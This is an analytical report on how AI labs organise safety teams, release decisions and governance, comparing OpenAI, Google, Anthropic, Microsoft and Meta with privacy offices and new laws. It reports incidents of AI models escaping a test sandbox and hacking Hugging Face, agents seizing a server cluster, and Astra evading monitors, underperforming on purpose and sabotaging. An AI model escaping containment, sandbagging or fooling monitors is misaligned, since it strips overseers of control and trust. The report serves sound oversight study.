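OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the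 change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still make up a team. That depends on facts OpenAI has not made public, such as whether the groups share a budget and whether anyone below Jain is responsible for comparing the risks.

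The Preparedness team used to have its own leader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists a head of Preparedness as well as a head of safety systems. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team only since February, according to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). The spokesperson's statement named Jain but no head of Preparedness.

A separate leader could matter because some risks span more than one field. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if it can also pursue a long plan without human direction, because it might then get around the controls OpenAI uses to contain it. A cybersecurity expert might recognize only the hacking risk. Jain can assess the two abilities together, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

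The Preparedness change may have been part of a plan already under way, since Chen had announced his reorganization earlier in July. But the timing looked bad. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* dates the decision to just days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company.

### Who decides on a release

Whichever account is right, the change did not alter who formally decides on a release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), assigns release decisions to the advisory group, the company's executives and the board.

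If OpenAI trains a model that seems unusually good at hacking, staff test it and send a report to the advisory group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level. A model at the High level could, for instance, automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

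Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and suggest better ones.

But the group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He or his designee also appoints the group's members, who serve for one year at a time, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Executives can decide without the group, because OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster" a release by failing to reach a view. The framework doesn't give members the protection from removal that Facebook's compliance officers have.

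The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it could ask the company to delay a release until certain risks had been reduced. He declined to say whether it had ever done so.

Executives also make the final decision on changes to the framework, after the advisory group makes a recommendation. Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The current framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. These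 limits are sensible, but the executives who judge whether the company has met them would also benefit from a faster release.

### What followed the warning about Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a restricted test environment, hacked through OpenAI's network to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet released one of the models. Safety experts said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that the models may already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary halt.

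OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It let models run code again fairly quickly, under tighter restrictions, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

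On August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

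OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This pause can easily be confused with the response to Astra's rating. The company held back certain larger training runs for longer, but those were for future versions of Astra. It restarted the largest of these on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

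On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first public warning.

The product also changed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps for both models in a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

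These safeguards required a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Superalignment had been promised a similar percentage, though of a different total. But monitoring now ran as part of the research itself, so researchers could not easily continue the work while withholding resources from the safety team.

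But one of the safeguards had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and released the model while continuing to investigate. The advisory group's recommendation would show whether the company's own experts agreed with that judgment.

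### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. It could reasonably argue that the rule didn't require a complete halt, because the company had specified those requirements when it announced the possible Critical rating.

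An outsider can't easily check this, because OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. The framework's detailed examples of safeguards are for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on August 18. OpenAI was therefore developing the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding whether Astra met it.

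The safeguards may still have been adequate. OpenAI changed the model, restricted access and accepted delays to its research, which is much stronger evidence than a new policy or job title. But these actions don't show how much influence the safety staff had. In its August and September statements, OpenAI did not say who had proposed each pause, whether anyone had objected, or who had made the final decision. Executives also had good reasons to slow down after a public attack on another company, regardless of what their safety team advised.

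In late September, within a month of releasing Astra, OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected a delay. Companies rarely announce that they have held back a model their customers would want. If safety staff recommended the delay against the wishes of research leaders, that would be very good evidence that safety staff had kept their influence. If research leaders proposed it, that would support Chen's view that integration makes researchers responsible for safety, but it wouldn't show that safety staff could win a dispute.

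### Criticism since the reorganization

Obsolete, a publication very critical of OpenAI, reported that a group of AI agents, including Astra, had taken control of an entire cluster of the company's research servers after the Hugging Face attack. It also reported that OpenAI did not let outside investigators examine the takeover. If so, the investigators could not assess one of the incidents that would best show how well the new safeguards worked.

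In October, David Robinson criticized OpenAI's safety culture. Leike had complained about it more than two years earlier, when the company still had a separate Superalignment team. OpenAI reorganized several times between the two complaints, which suggests that the placement of safety staff may not be the main cause. Executives' priorities could weaken a safety team whether it is separate or embedded in another organization.

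### How the new arrangement does on the four tests

Safety staff appear to have better early access than they did before the summer. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it internally, and it applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools. That gap existed before the July reorganization, so the reorganization didn't cause it. The attack probably did more than Chen's memo to make OpenAI close it.

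The escalation route is less clear. The board committee can demand reports from executives, but the framework doesn't give the head of safety a direct line to the committee. If Glaese or Chen rejected Jain's advice, the committee might hear about it only from the executives who had overruled her. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendations, with some exceptions for sensitive information. These rights help someone who already suspects a problem.

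In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send assessors to work inside the company. The arrangement includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. The assessors don't depend on Glaese for promotion, so they may be able to raise points that her staff can't. But OpenAI chose to invite them, whereas Facebook had to accept an assessor under the FTC's order. The OpenAI assessors' value will become clearer if they publish something the company would have preferred to keep private.

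Safety staff can interrupt research, though they share this power with the security and research teams. If monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts all three teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so a safety specialist doesn't first have to prove that the danger is real. OpenAI has not said how often staff have used this power or whether a research leader has ever reversed a pause.

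The safety teams have much less power over releases, because executives make those decisions. The most useful missing evidence would be a dated list of the advisory group's recommendations and what executives decided on each. Even a count would help if it also showed how often the group had asked the company to give up something significant.

The safety teams have done worst at surviving reorganizations. The advisory group has existed since 2023 and the framework has remained in force through several changes of staff, but the people who use these procedures have been less secure in their posts. Safety Systems has had three leaders since the start of 2024, Lilian Weng, Heidecke and Jain, and Jain took the job only while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. If OpenAI appoints someone else, that person will be the fourth to hold the post in less than three years, and will need to win the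 trust of researchers whose work may have to stop.

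## How Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta place their safety work

A month after OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive, Google prepared to move about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Anthropic keeps its safety researchers beside the people who train its models. Microsoft has a central office with staff in product groups, and Meta moved most of its specialists into a product organization in 2023.

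### Google's two changes in 2024

Google has reorganized its AI reviewers before. Jen Gennai set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to check whether products followed the company's AI Principles. The team brought experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice to work with product and engineering teams, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In early 2024 Gennai left, and 90% of the team moved to the trust and safety group within global affairs, Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported.

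That April, Google moved other specialists the opposite way, transferring its Responsible AI teams from the research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled," as Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In the same memo, he promised the central trust and safety team more investment in testing. The division of labor was sensible because specialists at DeepMind could influence a model during training while the central team compared products across the company. It was still visible in February 2026, when the heads of the two groups, Richardson and King (2026), signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* together.

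Executives can change the rules these reviewers apply, wherever the reviewers sit in the company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses of their AI and gradually dropped that position between 2024 and 2026. A reviewer who faithfully applied her company's principles might have rejected a military project in 2023 and approved the same project in 2026, without losing any formal authority.

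### The move to global affairs in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini's development, and now reports to Pichai, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google was under pressure at the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis told Fortune for *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) that Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab.

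Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported the plan to move the responsibility team. The details come from press reports based on an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives early September as the date.

The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Its staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter summary of the Journal's article. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would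 help them shape safety across its models and products.

Other safety teams, which work on model behavior, privacy and security, remain in DeepMind, and the responsibility team keeps its access to DeepMind's computing power, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. This is an unsigned summary that doesn't name individual researchers, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the people who train Gemini to refuse dangerous requests will work beside its developers, while the people who test those refusals will work elsewhere. A good argument for this separation is that researchers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safeguards.

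### Why this is a different risk

At OpenAI, the main worry is that safety staff now answer to someone who is also responsible for research progress. A tester in Google's global affairs organization doesn't have that problem, because a bad result doesn't make her own manager miss a launch. But her manager has another interest in the results, because the organization's lobbyists may want to persuade governments that Google's models don't need stricter rules. A finding that Gemini gives useful help with a pathogen would make that harder.

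The pressure would probably have more effect on what the team writes down and publishes than on when a model is released. Kokotajlo complained of similar pressure on research at OpenAI. But people who deal with regulators also have good reasons to fear a scandal, and they might support a delay that research leaders would resist. One way to tell which influence is stronger is to check whether Google's published test results become vaguer after the move.

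The staff's other worry, about access, is easier to assess. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new model gets a full assessment for severe risks before its first outside release. A later version gets one only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if the change could undermine the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Staff check various versions of a model for such changes after a round of post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves.

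Somebody close to development has to notice those changes. A tester in another division can use DeepMind's computers and still not know that a stronger version exists. Even if she finds out, she may struggle as much to get technical changes made as the privacy engineers in legal departments did.

To make up for this loss, the team would need to prevail more often when it raises a problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester inside DeepMind has a 0.7 chance of spotting a problem early and a 0.4 chance of prevailing once she raises it. Her influence is the product of the two, 0.28. If the move reduces her chance of spotting the problem to 0.5, her chance of prevailing has to rise to 0.56 to keep her influence the same. A separate reporting line could achieve that, but only if the head of global affairs is willing to take a dispute with Kavukcuoglu to Pichai.

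Several engineers told Fortune they feared the firewall between DeepMind and its parent company was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy. No public evidence since September shows whether the responsibility team now sees models later than it used to, or whether Google has rejected more of its advice.

### Who can delay a Gemini model

DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases," according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2026). Products that use the models go through separate reviews, some by central risk experts. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities but doesn't approve launches.

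The forum therefore has formal authority over a release and is part of the organization that builds the model. Before the move, the weapons testers and the forum were both part of DeepMind. The testers now bring their results from outside, and the report doesn't explain whether they can vote or appeal.

If a model reaches one of the danger thresholds in Google's safety framework, Google can release it only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name that body. Its governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures". An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes other parts of the update but calls this section "thin" and finds limited external accountability.

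The framework also lets reviewers consider what other companies have released. If public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google's model probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

There is little evidence that anyone has used the power to delay. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, but Nolan doesn't attribute the delay to safety, and Google had also lost several senior Gemini researchers. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety report. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, told Fortune (2025) that such lapses were "particularly disappointing" because the labs had promised governments these reports. Because the report was late, outsiders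 couldn't check the testing when people started using the model, though this doesn't prove that the testing itself was late.

Google did better with Gemini 3. It published its reasons for judging the model safe to release, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other outside evaluators. Outsiders can learn more from this than from an organization chart, though it doesn't show whether the evaluators' findings changed the model.

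### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic makes one executive, the responsible scaling officer, accountable for its main safety policy. In 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. Like Mia Glaese at OpenAI, he was therefore responsible for both research and safety. Anthropic's alignment researchers work in the same organization as the people who train its Claude models, and they examine new models before release.

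Under the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, staff wrote a report on whether a model had dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards were good enough. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the final decision, then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic set up the trust, a group with no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the board. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but neither had to approve each model.

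The third version, from February 2026, weakened the most important promise. Anthropic had previously committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it no longer promised to pause alone while competitors continued. It argued that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. In return, it promised to publish regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

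This change reduces the influence of a safety researcher who thinks the safeguards are inadequate, because she can no longer point to a rule that requires a pause. She can still insist that the company explain itself, but like a privacy officer without a consent order, she depends more on the judgment of executives, who have more freedom to go ahead.

Anthropic has restricted models on safety grounds, but its executives could also change a security rule shortly before they had to meet it. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered.

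In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. This is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety. It is weaker evidence of the responsible scaling officer's influence, because Anthropic's responsible scaling policy didn't require the restriction, according to the model's system card, the company's report on its testing. Anthropic's public documents also don't show whether safety staff proposed the restriction or had to overcome opposition to it.

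### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, provides better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's internal checks. In October 2026 it published a review of the part of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

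METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Those abilities are growing quickly, so if the safeguards aren't what keeps the risk low, the conclusion can't be carried over to the next report.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The company might therefore have written a similarly reassuring report about a more dangerous model. Anthropic's safety researchers probably have better access to its models than almost any embedded specialist in the privacy studies had to a product. METR's criticism suggests that even very good access isn't enough when nobody yet has reliable tests for the problem.

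METR saw examples that were left out of the public version of the report, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for showing a critic this material and letting it publish an unfavorable judgment. But METR was reviewing an argument about risk. It had no power to hold back a model, and we can't tell from its findings whether Anthropic's own safety staff had that power.

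### Microsoft's central office and its lost ethics team

Microsoft has had a central Office of Responsible AI since 2019, in the part of the company that handles law and policy. The office writes the company's rules, and specialists in the product groups help engineers apply them. In May 2023 nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. Most members of the privacy networks that Bamberger and Mulligan described also had another job.

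Microsoft's product teams must report "sensitive uses" to the central office for review. These are projects that could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. For the most capable models, the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves decisions on serious risks to executive officers or people they choose. It also commits Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk.

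The central office can point to at least one clear change. In June 2022, alongside a new version of its responsible AI rules, Microsoft announced that it would remove features that claimed to infer people's emotions, age or gender from their faces. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. The change affected a product already on sale, though probably not one that earned Microsoft much money.

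Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that the tests had taken place before the board reviewed them. The board's formal authority didn't prevent the tests because the product team hadn't asked for its approval.

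Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams turn the central office's principles into designs. The team had about 30 people at its largest, but in October 2020 the company moved most of them into other teams, leaving seven, Platformer reported in 2023. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed." He said the team was evolving, with more of its energy going into individual product teams.

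The seven who remained worked on the risks of Microsoft's AI products. They warned that Bing Image Creator, which generates images from text, could hurt artists by copying their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting that proposal. The company said it had changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023, during much larger layoffs.

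Microsoft said it had kept the Office of Responsible AI and added people doing responsible AI work across its product teams. That may be true, but one former employee told Platformer that product staff would look at the office's principles and not know how they applied. A company can keep a central office and its rules but lose the people who explained those rules to product staff.

The public evidence can't show that embedding failed in this case, though it is often cited as an example. Nobody has published what happened to the people who joined product teams in 2020, and they may have changed many designs. The seven people who lost their jobs in 2023 were the ones who had stayed in the separate team. Microsoft has not described an arrangement for responsible AI as strong as the one it later built for security.

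### Meta's transfer to generative AI products

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members joined its generative AI product organization, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said both groups would continue to support responsible AI across the company. A year earlier, it had disbanded the Responsible Innovation team that Krieger once led.

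Meta's Responsible AI team may have had little formal authority to lose. Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice. Joining the product organization could have given these specialists earlier access and fewer negotiations, but it also gave them managers whose main job was to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

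Meta now reviews its products and its most advanced models separately. Products go through the company-wide Risk Review. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised not to release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing a "critical" risk one. Senior executives make these decisions. Meta's most advanced models now come from Meta Superintelligence Labs, created in 2025, and it isn't publicly clear whether the safety specialists there answer to anyone outside the lab.

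In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Approval by policy staff didn't prevent the problem, even though they had no product to launch. Google's testers now also depend on the judgment of policy staff.

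A regulator has publicly delayed the launch of a Meta AI product, but there is no comparable public example of Meta's safety staff holding back a model against the wishes of its product leaders. In June 2024 the company postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to stop plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. The assistant began to appear in Europe in March 2025.

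| Company | Where safety staff report | Who can delay a release | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Weapons testers to global affairs; model behavior, privacy and security teams to DeepMind (press reports) | DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Outside evaluators and early access for the UK AI Security Institute, as with Gemini 3 |
| Anthropic | The research organization, with a responsible scaling officer over the policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | METR's published review, without power over releases |
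| Microsoft | A central office in legal and policy; specialists in product groups | Executive officers or people they choose | No regular outside reviewer of releases publicly identified |
| Meta | Mostly the product organization after 2023; the line inside its newest lab is unclear | Senior executives | Regulators, and the FTC's required assessor for privacy |

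## Which conditions carry over from privacy offices to frontier AI labs

The experience of privacy and risk officers suggests that five conditions help specialists keep their influence: they see plans early, someone outside the product line judges their work, the product team can't skip the review, disputes can reach top management or the board, and an outside body can punish the company for failures. Frontier labs could copy all five, but some would matter more in a lab than in a privacy office, and others would be harder to achieve.

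### Early access has to start during training

A privacy specialist who joins during an app's design is early enough, because the app usually can't misuse customers' data until it has customers. But an AI model can do harm before its release. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably during development and go unnoticed. Labs also use unreleased models for their own work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list misuse by insiders, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers at this stage in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

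The case for early access is therefore even stronger in a lab than in a privacy office, but attending the research team's meetings isn't enough. Evaluators have to test versions of the model while training continues, see how staff use it, and have enough computing power to run their tests. Google's weapons testers reportedly kept their computing power when they moved, but still feared they would no longer be able to see the Gemini teams' work.

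Safety researchers have one advantage over most privacy specialists: they often develop the methods that make a model usable, while an app usually works just as well without its privacy engineer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make it less likely to give dangerous advice and better at following ordinary instructions. A research team that excluded the people who work on this training would get a worse model.

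### Who should appraise safety staff

This overlap complicates appraisal. When a researcher trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the head of research can judge much of her work fairly, because it improves the product. But when an evaluator looks for dangerous requests that the model still answers, her findings are mostly bad news for the head of research. Schuett warns that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training, and may play down worrying results, consciously or not, because they want to release it.

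The case for appraising staff outside the research line is therefore strong for evaluators but weaker for researchers who build safeguards. Labs should probably also give these jobs to different people because, as in the X-FAB case, nobody can independently review their own choices.

A lab's safety record is little help in appraising an evaluator. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about ten releases in three years. If each release by a careless lab had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each release by a careful lab a 0.1% chance, the careless lab would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster, compared with 99% for the careful one. The central office would therefore have to judge an evaluator by the quality of her tests, which takes technical skill.

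Safety researchers can also protect themselves by threatening to leave. Few people can do their work and rival labs want to hire them, so a respected researcher may win a dispute that a privacy officer would lose. But the threat works best for researchers whose methods the lab needs, and they lose this leverage once they leave. OpenAI kept releasing models after Sutskever, Leike and many of its AGI safety researchers had left.

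### A release decision that the research team cannot waive

A compulsory decision is more practical in a lab than in Meta's privacy program, because a lab has few enough major releases to examine each one closely. The case for this condition is strong, but the decision has to cover more than release, because staff may already have used the model for months and let it run code on the company's systems. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it internally, and a lab could require similar approval before it continues a risky training run.

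A compulsory decision can still be wrong, because nobody can list everything a model can do, whereas a privacy reviewer can often find out what data a feature collects by reading its code. Schuett adds that developers have little historical data on these risks, and that tests become less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators and research leaders will therefore disagree about ambiguous results, and the rule for release decisions should specify who has to prove their case. It could follow OpenAI's rule for suspected security breaches by a model, under which staff pause the work unless they can quickly show that the alarm was false.

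### Getting a dispute to the board

Outsiders can often examine a phone app and discover that it collects too much data. Evidence that an unreleased model is dangerous may exist only in the lab's own test results, so nobody outside the lab can raise the alarm if executives ignore it. Safety evaluators therefore need a way to reach the board more than privacy officers do. But Schuett points out that directors work part-time and rely on information from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

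Schuett's solution is internal audit, a team that checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to executives. Internal audit is part of the three lines of defense, an arrangement common in banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could use it. Research and product leaders form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk and legal specialists form the second line and both help those leaders and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line and check the work of the other two. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is safe enough to release, and the head of audit might add that the tests behind this judgment were poor.

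Schuett says that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and suggests that companies generally avoid making them the second line. An embedded researcher who answers to the head of research would then count as one of the builders. A lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers and still have nobody whose job is to challenge its research leaders.

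Internal auditors could also protect people who raise concerns. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The auditors could take the case to the board without making sensitive information public.

These extra layers cost money and can slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's methods, and that repeating the work could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and might benefit the company too. But a delay of that length could now take up most of a release cycle, so executives would probably resist it much more strongly.

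Gomez and colleagues offer a partial answer by comparing kinds of audit. An audit of the model itself needs scarce specialists, interferes most with releases and goes out of date quickly. An audit of how the company makes decisions, including who can override a safety control and how a dispute reaches the board, costs much less and barely slows a release. A lab could start with an audit of its decision-making, which would show how much influence its safety staff have.

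Another objection is that embedded evaluators, central testers, auditors and outside assessors may run similar tests and interrupt the same researchers. Schuett accepts that this can waste effort, but he prefers too much coverage to a gap when the risks are catastrophic. A more serious danger is that each group assumes another has checked. Critics of the three lines of defense model also say that the second line often gets too close to the people who earn the profits and sees only what they choose to show it.

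Most large companies have adopted the arrangement anyway. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization used it. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did. That survey was small and measured only managers' impressions, so the arrangement seems a sensible design for labs, but its benefits have not been demonstrated.

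### What the law requires of internal roles

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks. The Act's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and Gomez and colleagues say that many frontier labs have signed it. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, divides responsibility much as Schuett proposes.

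The code presumes that a large company has met its rule on internal roles if four groups share the work:

- a board committee or similar independent body oversees risk management;
- executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates;
- another executive, who is not responsible for research or products, supports and monitors them;
- internal auditors or an equivalent group report to the board on whether all this is adequate.

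Under this presumption, someone responsible for both research and safety, as Mia Glaese is at OpenAI, couldn't be the monitoring executive, though the company could give that role to someone else. The code partly supports both sides in the argument over OpenAI's reorganization, because it makes research leaders take responsibility for risks but requires somebody else to check them.

Signatories' boards must also monitor whether safety teams have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and it must explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided to proceed. But the company writes its own criteria and makes the judgment itself.

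California's SB 53 is less specific about roles. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law doesn't specify who carries out this review or whom they report to.

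Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, so a safety specialist can now cite a legal duty as well as company policy. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could apparently loosen a rule and release the model before explaining the change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has requirements similar to those in California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California (Wiley Rein, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with less could be exempt from many of their requirements.

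| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal roles | Separate executives to manage and monitor risk, plus board oversight and audit | Governance practices that the company chooses | Governance practices that the company chooses |
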